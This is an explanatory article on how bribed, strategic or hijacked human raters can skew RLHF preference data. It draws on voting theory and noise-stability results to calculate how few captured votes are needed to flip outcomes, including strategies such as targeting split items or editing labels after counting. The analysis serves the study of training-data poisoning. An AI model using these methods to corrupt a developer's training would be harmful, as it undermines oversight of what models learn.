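# How a few manipulated raters can change what an AI model learns from human feedback

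## How raters' judgments are combined to train an AI model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. The model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of human writing, and at that stage it reproduces whatever is common in the collection, including much that its developer does not want. The developer then pays raters (also called annotators or labelers) to compare answers, fits a second model to their choices, and trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

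Far fewer people rate a model's answers than use the model. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real prompts. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. Some training doesn't need human raters, because a program can check a proof or a piece of code, and some developers have one language model grade another. But as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, there is no simple check for whether a story is engaging, and developers still pay for human judgments on questions like that.

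Some raters' judgments may be dishonest. A company, government or political group could bribe raters, place its own people among them, or take over their accounts. How far these manipulated raters can move the trained model depends on how many there are and on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many raters' judgments into one result. Voting theorists have studied the same problem in elections, and statisticians in corrupted data. The rule is harder to identify in RLHF than in an election because much of it is contained in a training formula.

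### From a click to a changed model

A rater sees a prompt $x$ with two answers and clicks on the better one. The prompt, the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$ become one row in a dataset. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the steps that follow. If several raters judged the same item, the developer combines their votes, for instance by majority. The developer next trains a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

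To get from clicks to scores, the developer has to assume something about how the two relate. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The reward model is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training searches for the parameters that make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising a loss, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write as

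$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-))\big)\Big).$$

The loss is a sum over comparisons and doesn't include who the rater was. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the rater's identity "hidden context", meaning that it affects the labels but the reward model never receives it as an input. A person who supplies a thousand labels therefore has a thousand times the weight of a person who supplies one.

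A label has more effect when it disagrees with the current scores. The derivative of one term of the sum with respect to the score gap has size $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, which is the probability that the current scores assign to the opposite click. If the scores give the better answer a 90% chance of being chosen, an honest label in its favour has an effect of size 0.1, and a false label against it has an effect of size 0.9 in the other direction. These effects balance when nine labels in ten are honest, so minimizing the loss makes the predicted probability match the observed proportion of labels.

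Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, 70 prefer A, and the reward model can give each answer any score. The gap between the two fitted scores is then $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. If ten of the 100 raters switch from A to B, the gap falls by about half, to $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41.

Optimisation then enlarges whatever gap remains. In the standard set-up that Halpern and colleagues describe, the language model $\pi$ maximises

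$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage and the KL term measures how far the new model has drifted from it. The ideal solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales. Take $\beta = 5$ and suppose that the old model produced A and B equally often. With the honest labels, the new model gives A about 99% of the time. If 25 of the 100 raters switch sides, so that A has 45 votes, it gives A only 27% of the time. This is the effect Halpern and colleagues have in mind when they warn that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow large later on.

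### Training without a reward model, and votes from users

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal in one step. Since the ideal solution multiplies old probabilities by $e^{\beta r}$, one can turn the relation round and read a score off the language model itself: $r(x,y)$ equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)}$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

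$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \sum \log\left(1 + \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)\right).$$

(Many texts, including *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter on combining preferences, write $\beta$ where this formula has $1/\beta$.) With DPO, the developer no longer trains a reward model or runs reinforcement learning, but the labels still enter as one anonymous sum, so raters count in the same way as before.

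Developers can also collect judgments from users. With a thumbs-up button, users rate a single answer instead of comparing two. A developer can train a model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up and use that prediction as the score, or can pair an approved answer with a rejected one to the same prompt and proceed as before. Other services ask users to compare answers directly. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents 6,858 votes from Arena, a public site where people enter a prompt, receive websites built by two unnamed models, and choose the one they prefer. The dataset excludes ties and includes only votes from people who spent between one and ten minutes with the websites. User votes differ from paid ones in ways that matter for manipulation, since nobody hires the voters and they write the prompts themselves.

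### How many raters, and how many on each item

The largest workforces of raters belong to companies that publish little about them. Some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document obtained by Cox (*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026). Public datasets are smaller and far better documented.

Two papers from 2026 show the scale of specialised datasets. *PrivacyAlign*, on how AI agents handle private information, has 3,516 human annotations of 1,350 pairs of responses, an average of 2.6 per pair. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, on how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, has 821 judgments from 87 people. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used more than 6,400 raters for HelpSteer3-Preference, a general dataset. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025)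 describes another general dataset, Community Alignment, for which 3,603 people were hired in five countries, and compares it with two older datasets, PRISM and Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022).

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Raters per item | Average rater's share of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 | over 6,400 | 3 to 5 | under 0.02% |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 | 3,603 | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts | 0.03% |
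| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 | 0.07% |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 169,352 | 115 | 1 | 0.9% |

The last column is one divided by the number of raters. An average HH-RLHF rater supplied nearly 1,500 comparisons, and five average raters together supplied over 4% of the data. Relying on so few raters was not unusual at the time. *HelpSteer* (2023), NVIDIA's first dataset of this kind, used about 200 raters for 37,120 samples.

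A few very busy raters probably did not make most of the comparisons in Community Alignment, because they would have pulled the mean well above the median. The median rater made 67 comparisons, and the mean is about 65. PRISM is similar, with a median of 19 and a mean of 18. For HH-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues list the median as unknown, and the released data do not separate one rater's labels from another's, so no one can tell from the public files how much of the dataset came from its ten busiest raters.

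When several raters judge the same item, their scores can be combined before training. Wang and colleagues had three to five people score each pair of answers from −3 to 3, with the sign showing which answer they preferred. They kept the three scores closest to one another, dropped the item if those three differed by more than 2, and otherwise took the rounded average. Suppose three people judge an item, and two honest raters prefer answer A while an attacker controls the third. The mildest possible disagreement is +1, +1 and −1, which averages to a third and rounds to zero. That counts as a tie, and the team did not train on ties. Any stronger disagreement removes the item altogether, so the attacker can keep this item out of training but cannot reverse its preference. An even easier way to remove it is to mark both answers as invalid, because the team dropped every item that even one rater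 marked this way.

When only one person rates an item, that person can reverse the label by choosing the other answer, and there is no second vote to contradict it. In Coyne's description of the pipeline, an item's labels are combined only "if more than one" rater judged it, and this step never happens for HH-RLHF or PRISM. Instead, different raters' judgments are combined when the reward model is fitted. If one person labels a question about rent and another labels a question about tax, their labels interact only in the shared parameters $\theta$, through features the answers have in common, such as length, tone or willingness to refuse. Each label therefore shifts scores on prompts that the rater never saw. The protection against a false label comes from other people's labels on similar prompts, and there may be very few of these on a rare subject.

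Even a dataset with overlapping raters may contain items that only one person judged. In Community Alignment, the shared prompts only open the conversation. Each rater writes their own prompts from the second turn on, so nobody else judges the same items. Arena users also write their own prompts, so each comparison gets only one vote. When an item does have several votes, Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce them to a majority label before fitting the model, which makes a 3–2 split look the same as 5–0. Fitting the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to applying a voting rule called the Borda count, and taking majorities first changes the rule.

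### Careless, dissenting, strategic and captured raters

A label that differs from the rest can have several causes, and they call for different responses.

Careless raters answer without reading or thinking, partly because they are rushed. Fortune (2023) reported that contractors checking answers for Google's Bard chatbot had deadlines as short as three minutes. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, a study outside AI training, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of carelessness. They paid eight people to classify each of several thousand Reddit posts by its stance on Brexit. Agreement with the majority label was 75% and 71% in the first two production batches, below the 80% the team expected from tests. The cause was a few prolific workers who answered at random or in a fixed pattern. All of them had met the usual entry requirements of at least a thousand earlier tasks and an approval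 rate of 98%.

Carelessness on a larger scale reportedly reached Google's training data. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., described a Scale AI programme meant to supply Google with subject experts. It reported that between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and chatbot-written text, and in many cases were paid. In a statement to Inc., reproduced in the blog post *AI Management* (2025), a Scale AI spokesman called the story full of inaccuracies and said the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents are good evidence that the spam existed, but the public accounts do not establish how much of it Google trained on.

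Dissenting raters, who answer honestly but disagree, are very common. Zhang and colleagues showed the same sets of four answers to representative samples in five countries, 15,000 people in all, and preferences varied widely within every country. Developers differ in how they treat dissenting raters. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained by RLHF, the researchers screened applicants for agreement with their own rankings. Anthropic's 2022 team did not filter by agreement and banned only a small number of people for very poor work. Coyne attributes the difference to whom each team thought raters represented. If raters represent the designers, a dissenter is making mistakes, but if they represent the public, the dissent is part of what the developer is trying to measure.

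Strategic raters misreport their preferences to move the result toward what they want. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning gives raters a reason to do this. In their example, an assistant for college applicants has mostly well-off users, who vote down information about a grant for poorer students. Suppose a poorer student wants that information to score above its main rival, an answer about choosing a campus. She can lower the campus answer's score by falsely voting against it whenever it appears beside something worse. Sabotage is a cruder form of misreporting. One contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described to Cox either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output, but doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too.

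Captured raters give the answers an attacker chooses. The attacker may have bribed them, hired them for the purpose, or bought their accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in logins for Outlier, a Scale AI platform, and for similar services. Because pay depends on the country of registration, workers in Kenya or India rent accounts in the names of Europeans and North Americans and split the pay with the owners. Reporters found a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members for the trade. One organiser told them that he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.

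The only evidence for the 40 accounts is the claim of a man looking for customers, and the reporters doubted the job title he gave himself. Another seller took 100 dollars from them and delivered nothing. The motive throughout was money, and nobody in the investigation was trying to steer a model. But someone who wanted to steer one could use the same market, and the number of raters on the project would then matter a great deal. Forty accounts with an average workload would be 35% of the raters behind HH-RLHF, about 1% of those behind Community Alignment, and 0.4% of a project with ten thousand contractors.

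Raters who use the same tool can also come under one person's influence without knowing it. Two of the contractors who spoke to Cox said that people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the rating, and a third person described being dismissed for it. Mercor, the firm that hired two of his sources, says its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. A hundred raters who each paste their items into the same chatbot will tend to make the same errors, so their labels are not a hundred separate opinions, and anyone who could influence that chatbot would influence all of their labels.

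Manipulated raters are hard to identify because honest raters are also inconsistent. In *PrivacyAlign*, two raters comparing the same pair of responses agreed on the better one 78% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and made the same choice only 68% of the time. A manipulated rater who lies on one item in ten would not stand out by disagreement alone.

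### What an attacker may control and know

An attacker's strength depends first on how many raters act together, $B$, out of a total of $n$. The ratio $B/n$ is only a starting point, because raters who label more than average have more influence. Labeling firms also serve many clients at once, so a coalition inside one firm might reach the training data of several developers. Scale AI, which managed most of the raters for HelpSteer3-Preference, has had customers including Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to AlgorithmWatch.

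An attacker's influence also depends on who chooses the items that raters judge. If the developer assigns items at random, captured raters see the attacker's chosen subject only as often as other raters do, and most of their work doesn't help the attacker. Some systems give raters more choice. Cox reports that contractors on Project Lily pick tasks from a dashboard, though his account does not make clear how much they can see before choosing. Where raters write their own prompts, as in Arena and most of Community Alignment, an attacker can direct every captured vote at the chosen subject.

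A captured rater who knows the instructions and checks can more easily pass for an honest one. Under a rule for OpenAI's contractors, reviewers who suspect a colleague of using AI must not tell that colleague why, because people hide it more easily once they know the signs. Such information is hard to keep secret among thousands of temporary workers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 documents from Scale AI's projects that anyone with the link could view and, in some cases, edit. At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google.

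Being able to see the other votes makes a large difference to an attacker when several raters judge each item. Under a majority vote of three, a captured vote matters only if the other two split, which would happen on about 22% of items at *PrivacyAlign*'s rate of agreement. An attacker who can see the votes will use captured raters only on those items. Without that information, nearly four in five captured votes will have no effect. Wang and colleagues asked for independent judgments, and raters in such a project cannot directly see what the others chose, but partial views exist. Contractors on OpenAI projects post examples in Slack channels and ask one another for advice, and the InstructGPT team answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

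## Random errors and the influence of a single rater

Under a majority vote of three, one rater's vote matters only when the other two split. The same reasoning gives an exact measure of how much a single rater can change the result on a panel of any size. When a panel chooses between outputs A and B, rater $i$'s vote $x_i$ is $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B. The voting rule is a function $f$ that turns the list of votes $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ into a winner, again $+1$ or $-1$. Under majority rule with an odd number of raters, $f(x)$ is the sign of $x_1 + \dots + x_n$. Under a dictatorship by rater 1, $f(x) = x_1$ and the other votes have no effect.

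### How often one vote decides

A rater is pivotal when changing that one vote, with all the others held fixed, changes the winner. Heilman (2021), in *Designing Stable Elections*, defines a voter's influence as the share of all $2^n$ possible lists of votes on which that voter is pivotal:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = P\big[f(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_n) \neq f(x_1,\dots,-x_i,\dots,x_n)\big].$$

Counting every list equally is the same as treating each vote as an independent toss of a fair coin. Voting theorists call this the impartial culture assumption.

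Under majority rule, a rater is pivotal exactly when the other $n-1$ votes split evenly. There are $\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}$ ways for that to happen out of $2^{n-1}$, and Stirling's approximation for factorials turns the ratio into

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(\mathrm{Maj}_n) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}.$$

A single rater's influence is 50% on a panel of three, 37.5% on a panel of five, 8% on a panel of 101 and 0.8% on a panel of 10,001. Influence falls roughly with the square root of the panel's size, so a panel 100 times as large only cuts each rater's influence to a tenth. In a dictatorship, one voter has 100% influence and everyone else has none.

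Other rules divide influence unevenly without going that far. A UN Security Council resolution needs the votes of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others. Heilman calculates that each permanent member has an influence of about 2.6%, and each of the others 0.26%. NVIDIA's rule removes an item if any rater marks it invalid, which gives every rater a similar veto.

Influence measures what a rater could do after seeing the other votes. On a panel of 101, a captured rater who always votes for A, without seeing the other votes, raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 54%. This gain is half the rater's influence, because an honest vote would have gone to A half the time anyway. Under some other voting rules, the gap between influence and gain can be much larger. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) describes a rule in which the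 first voter decides whether to accept or reverse the majority choice of the others. That voter is always pivotal, so their influence is 1, but they cannot use it to favor either side without knowing what the others chose.

In a two-stage vote, such as an electoral college, raters vote in groups and the majority of groups wins. A rater then has to be pivotal within a group, and the group has to be pivotal among the groups. With $m$ groups of $r$ raters each, multiplying the two probabilities gives

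$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi r}} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi m}} = \frac{2}{\pi\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{0.64}{\sqrt{n}},$$

compared with $0.80/\sqrt{n}$ for a simple majority. Each rater has about a fifth less influence, which might suggest that two-stage votes are harder to disturb. Random errors disturb them more.

### Random errors in an evenly split panel

Suppose each vote flips with probability $d$, independently of the others, and call the new list $y$. The noise stability of a rule is the average value of $f(x)f(y)$. It equals 1 if the errors never change the winner, and 0 if the new winner matches the old one half the time. If the noise stability is $S$, the errors change the winner with probability $(1-S)/2$.

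For a large panel under majority rule, the vote totals before and after the errors behave like two normally distributed quantities with correlation $1-2d$. One can picture them as the positions of a random point in the plane, measured along two axes that meet at an angle of $\arccos(1-2d)$. The totals have opposite signs when the point lies in one of the two wedges where the axes disagree, and these wedges fill a share of the plane equal to the angle divided by $\pi$. So the probability of a reversal approaches

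$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(1-2d).$$

The probability that errors reverse the result is 6.4% at an error rate of 1%, 14.4% at 5%, and 20.5% at 10%. On a panel of 101 raters, an error rate of 5% means about five wrong votes on a typical item, and they reverse the result about 14% of the time. For small $d$ the formula is close to $\frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{d}$, so cutting the error rate by three quarters only halves the number of reversals.

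In a two-stage vote, this formula applies twice. If errors flip 5% of the votes, about 14% of the groups change sides, and the final result then changes about 25% of the time.

| Rule | Influence of one rater | Reversals at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 1 for one rater, 0 for the rest | 5% |
| Simple majority | $0.80/\sqrt{n}$ | 14% |
| Two-stage majority | $0.64/\sqrt{n}$ | 25% |

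(The two majority rows are limits for large panels, with many large groups in the two-stage case.)

The gap widens when errors are very rare. Heilman compares a simple majority with a two-stage vote across 51 states of equal size and finds that reversals are about 5.7 times as likely in the two-stage vote. This is because each of the 51 states is as likely to change sides as a nationwide majority would be, and each is pivotal among the states about 11% of the time. In simulations using state sizes from the 2010 census, the factor is still above 4.

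Actual elections show the same weakness without any assumption about coin tosses. In the 2004 US presidential election, the winner led by about 3 million votes nationwide, but changing 59,301 votes in Ohio would have reversed the result.

### A panel that leans to one side

A majority vote is most vulnerable to random errors when raters are evenly split. If 61 raters on a panel of 101 prefer A, 40 prefer B, and each vote has a 5% chance of flipping, then on average three votes switch from A to B and two switch from B to A. A loses only if the switches away from it outnumber the switches toward it by at least 11, which happens about once in 25,000 tries.

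Random errors change the winner more often if 60% of the population prefers A and the developer draws a new panel of 101 raters for each item, because some panels split almost evenly by chance. The errors then change the winner a little over 2% of the time. Panels choose A about 98% of the time without errors and about 97% with them.

A single rater also has less influence when raters tend to favor one answer. If each rater independently prefers A with probability 60%, a given rater on a panel of 101 is pivotal about 1% of the time, compared with 8% when raters are equally likely to prefer either answer. On a panel of 1,001, the probability is below one in a billion. The formula $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ therefore applies only to contested items and greatly overstates one rater's influence on the others.

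Large panels can outvote independent errors because the errors move the split between two answers toward 50% but never past it. If 5% of ratings are flipped at random, a 60% preference for A becomes 59%. Mossel presents a result that Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter independently favors the better option with the same probability above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1. A reward model doesn't get quite the same protection, since its scores depend on the size of the majority as well as which answer the majority prefers. Going from 60% to 59% reduces the gap between the two answers' fitted scores from 0.41 to 0.36, about a tenth, however many raters there are.

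### The Majority Is Stablest theorem

Could some cleverer rule resist random errors better than a simple majority? Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved that in large, evenly split electorates the answer is essentially no, provided that no voter has much influence. Call a rule balanced if each option wins on half of all possible lists of votes. For any error rate $d$ above zero and up to one half, and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a threshold $\tau > 0$ such that every balanced rule whose influences are all at most $\tau$ has

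$$\text{noise stability} \;\leq\; \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(1-2d) + \varepsilon.$$

The first term on the right is the noise stability of majority rule in a large electorate, and it corresponds to the reversal formula above. The proof replaces the coin-toss votes with normally distributed numbers, which changes little when every influence is small. It then uses Christer Borell's 1985 theorem that the most stable way to divide a normally distributed cloud of points in two is with a flat cut, such as the one a majority vote makes.

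Both conditions are necessary. Without balance, a rule that always picks A would be the most stable, since no error can change its result. Without the limit on influence, dictatorship would be the most stable, because its result changes only when the dictator's vote flips. At a 5% error rate, errors change the dictatorship's result 5% of the time and the majority's 14% of the time.

Dictatorship is the most stable balanced rule, and Mossel gives a short proof. Any rule can be expanded into a weighted sum of products of votes, such as $x_1$, $x_2x_5$ or $x_1x_3x_4$, in which the squares of the weights add up to 1. Random errors multiply the contribution of a product of $k$ votes by $(1-2d)^k$. A balanced rule has no constant term, so every contribution is multiplied by at most $1-2d$, and the noise stability cannot exceed $1-2d$. A rule reaches that limit only if it is a weighted sum of single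 votes. The only such sums that always equal $+1$ or $-1$ are one voter's vote and its opposite.

In a preference dataset with one rater per item, such as HH-RLHF or PRISM, that rater is a dictator for the item. In one sense these labels are very resistant to random slips. But the majority's 14% reversal rate comes from panels with no real preference, where a reversal matters little. If the population leans 60–40 toward A, a single rater with a 5% error rate chooses A only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the panel of 101. Rules that spread influence widely are somewhat less stable on evenly split questions, but they prevent any one rater from deciding the result.

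The theorem is less informative about panels of realistic size. Mossel and colleagues' version with explicit error bounds shows that a rule can beat the majority's limit by at most a constant times $\log\log(1/\tau)/\log(1/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the largest influence of any single rater. This fraction is about 0.37 when $\tau$ is 8%, as on a panel of 101, and still about 0.28 for a majority vote of a million people. The theorem is a reason to expect majority rule to do well on practical panels, but it doesn't guarantee a particular margin.

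### More than two options

When raters pick one favorite out of three or more outputs, the natural counterpart of majority rule is plurality, where the output with the most votes wins. Computer scientists conjectured in 2004 that, under similar conditions, plurality is the most stable rule in this setting, but this has been much harder to prove.

The results so far depend on the correlation $\rho$ between original and altered votes. Each vote stays the same with probability $\rho$ and otherwise becomes a random choice among the options. For three options, *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10* (2023) covered positive correlations below 1/10. Heilman's *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) extended this to 2/5, where the noise is still very heavy and errors change 40% of the votes. Heilman's 2021 survey also reports a proof for correlations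 close to 1, where errors are very rare, but there is no proof for the range between. For four or more options, the corresponding geometric conjecture was still open in October 2026, according to Heilman's *On the Propeller Conjecture* (2026).

The conjecture is false for three or more options unless they all have equal chances of winning. With only two options, a majority vote with a shifted threshold remains the most stable rule even when one option wins more often.

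Raters who rank several outputs give more information than raters who pick only a favorite. For such rankings, Heilman (2022) conjectures in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* that the Borda count is the most stable of the rules that never elect an option that loses every head-to-head comparison. Plurality can elect such an option. Heilman proves that the Borda conjecture holds wherever the plurality conjecture does, so the 2026 proof also covers the Borda count for three options under equally heavy noise.

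Heilman's simulations compare plurality and the Borda count with four other ranked rules, two of which appear in the table below. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices, and Copeland's rule picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests. The table shows how often the winner changed when each ballot had the stated probability of being replaced by a random ranking.

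| Rule | 3 options, 1% replaced | 3 options, 10% replaced | 4 options, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 20.9% | 25.1% |
| Borda count | 6.6% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| Instant runoff | 7.8% | 22.5% | 29.5% |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% | 31.2% |

For a majority vote between two options, the figures are 4.5% and 14.4%. The second matches the earlier result for 5% flips because half of the random replacements repeat the original vote. Every rule becomes less stable with more options, and the choice of rule matters most when errors are rare. The Borda count's good performance is relevant to AI training because fitting the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to applying it.

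### Errors that raters share

The main objection to all of these results is that real votes are neither evenly split nor independent. A majority vote is safer when votes lean towards one answer, as in the 60–40 panel, but it can be much less safe when votes depend on one another. Heilman accepts that a group of friends will read similar news and vote alike, but finds independence "somewhat plausible" for a large electorate. Independence is less plausible for raters on one project, who follow the same instructions, ask for advice in the same chat channels and may paste their items into the same chatbot.

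In the earlier example of a panel that favors A by 61 to 40, independent errors at a rate of 5% reverse the result once in 25,000 tries. If 11 of the 61 instead copy their answers from one tool that is also wrong 5% of the time, each rater is as accurate as before. But when the tool is wrong, all 11 votes switch to B, which then leads by 51 to 50 before anyone else errs. The other 90 raters' independent errors restore A's lead in about 31% of these cases, so the result reverses on about 3.4% of such items, more than 800 times as often as before.

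Adding raters doesn't solve the problem if they share a source of error. When the errors of any two raters have correlation $c$, averaging over $n$ raters reduces random error only as much as averaging over $n/(1+(n-1)c)$ independent raters would. At a correlation of 0.1, a panel of 101 raters reduces it about as much as nine independent raters would, and no panel, however large, does better than ten.

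Under dependence, the stage at which errors enter also matters. Kalai (2018), in *Thoughts on Noise and Quantum Computation*, illustrates this with voters who live in communities. Each voter first chooses between two candidates by an independent fair coin toss, then looks at the neighbors' choices. A voter switches if the other candidate's lead among the neighbors is so large that coin tosses would rarely produce it.

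In one example, 10,000 voters live in 100 communities of 100, and voters switch candidates when at least 57 of their community's 100 original opinions favor the other one. If those opinions are as random as coin tosses, each candidate gets a lead that large in just under 10% of communities. About 19 communities therefore vote as solid blocs, and the election depends almost entirely on which candidate has more blocs. If officials miscount a random 5% of the votes, the blocs stay largely intact and the winner changes only about 3% of the time. If the same 5% error affects the original opinions, some communities cross the threshold of 57, and each crossing moves dozens of votes. The winner then changes about a quarter of the time, compared with 14% when voters decide independently.

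Kalai shows that the contrast becomes extreme as the communities grow in number and size and the leads that voters count as decisive become rarer. In the limit, miscounting even 40% of the votes almost never changes the result, while a small error rate in the original opinions makes the result nearly unrelated to what it would have been without the errors. A developer who tested a labeling process by scrambling a few recorded clicks would be testing only the counting stage. The test would miss mistakes that raters make before they compare notes, which do far more damage at the same error rate.

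## How many captured raters it takes to change a majority

Random errors push votes in both directions and partly cancel out, while captured raters all push the same way. On an evenly split panel of 101 raters, random errors in about five votes reverse the result 14% of the time, but an attacker who controls five votes can reverse it up to 68% of the time. The attacker's success rate depends on when they choose the five votes and what they know by then.

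### Five votes on a panel of 101

Suppose an attacker wants output A to win and bribes five of the panel's 101 raters. Those five vote for A without seeing any other votes. Each of the other 96 raters is equally likely to choose A or B. A needs 51 votes, so it wins if at least 46 of the 96 choose it. That happens 69.5% of the time, compared with 50% without the bribes.

If the same five raters vote last, after seeing the other 96 votes, they can make either output win whenever between 46 and 50 of those votes are for A. This happens on 39% of panels. On the other 61%, the result is settled before they vote. Seeing the other votes doesn't improve A's chances, which stay at 69.5%, because five votes for A are the best way to help A whatever the others did. But it lets the captured raters answer honestly on the settled panels, which makes them harder to tell from everyone else.

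A stronger attacker waits until all 101 votes are in and then changes any five of them, as an employee with write access to the label database might. This can reverse the result whenever the winner has 55 votes or fewer, which is 68% of the time. If the attacker steps in only when B is ahead, A wins 84% of the time. Bribing five raters at random gives A only 69.5%, because two or three of them would have voted for A anyway, whereas this attacker changes only votes for B. An attacker who knew every rater's opinion in advance and bribed five supporters of B would do equally well.

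All of these figures assume the five captured votes are on the same panel. The attacker can't arrange this if the developer draws panels at random from a larger workforce. With 40 captured accounts among 10,000 contractors, a panel of 101 would include five or more of them about once in 20,000 draws.

### The square-root law

Call the number of votes for A minus the number for B A's lead. On an evenly split panel the lead is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ in either direction, or 10 votes on a panel of 101 and 100 votes on a panel of 10,001. A coalition matters if it is large enough to overcome a lead of that size. Write its size as $B = c\sqrt{n}$, and let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal quantity is below $z$. For large panels:

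- If $B$ captured raters vote blind for A, A wins with probability $\Phi(c)$.
- If they vote last, they can choose the winner with probability $2\Phi(c) - 1$.
- If the attacker changes $B$ votes after the count, the result can be reversed with probability $2\Phi(2c) - 1$, because each changed vote moves the lead by two.

| Votes controlled | On a panel of 101 | On 10,001 | On 1,000,001 | Blind: A wins | Voting last: can choose the winner | Changed after the count: can reverse |
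|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1\sqrt{n}$ | 1 | 10 | 100 | 54% | 8% | 16% |
| $0.5\sqrt{n}$ | 5 | 50 | 500 | 69% | 38% | 68% |
| $\sqrt{n}$ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 84% | 68% | 95% |
| $2\sqrt{n}$ | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 98% | 95% | over 99.9% |

A bigger panel therefore requires more captured raters but a smaller share of the panel. To give A an 84% chance of winning without seeing any votes, an attacker must capture about a tenth of a panel of 101, a hundredth of a panel of 10,001, and a thousandth of a panel of a million. This is a problem for a developer who hopes to settle a divisive question by asking more people.

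The same $\sqrt{n}$ scale applies to many voting rules with more than two options. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2018) studies coalitions of size $c\sqrt{n}$ among $n$ voters who rank the options independently, when every ranking has some chance of appearing and every option has a real chance of winning. It proves that the coalition's chance of changing the result rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $c$ grows. This holds both for a coalition fixed in advance and for the best coalition that could be chosen after seeing the votes.

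Their proof for small coalitions represents each set of ballots as a point whose coordinates are the shares of voters with each ranking. Under most common voting rules, a finite number of flat boundaries divide the space of these points into regions with different winners. Random variation moves the point by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a coalition of $c\sqrt{n}$ voters can move it by at most $2c/\sqrt{n}$. If $c$ is small, the point rarely lies close enough to a boundary for the coalition to push it across.

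Some rules have no such boundaries, and under them a single voter can change the winner. Mossel and colleagues describe a rule that numbers the options, adds up the numbers of everyone's first choices, divides the total by the number of options, and uses the remainder to pick the winner. Whoever votes last can elect any option, but a captured voter who can't see the other votes gains nothing.

Simulations give similar results on small panels. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, tested instant runoff with up to 128 voters and as many options, drawing the honest rankings at random. A coalition of about $\sqrt{n}$ voters who all cast the same ballot could elect a randomly chosen option about half the time. As in the theorem, the chance of success rose gradually with the coalition's size.

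### Margin of victory

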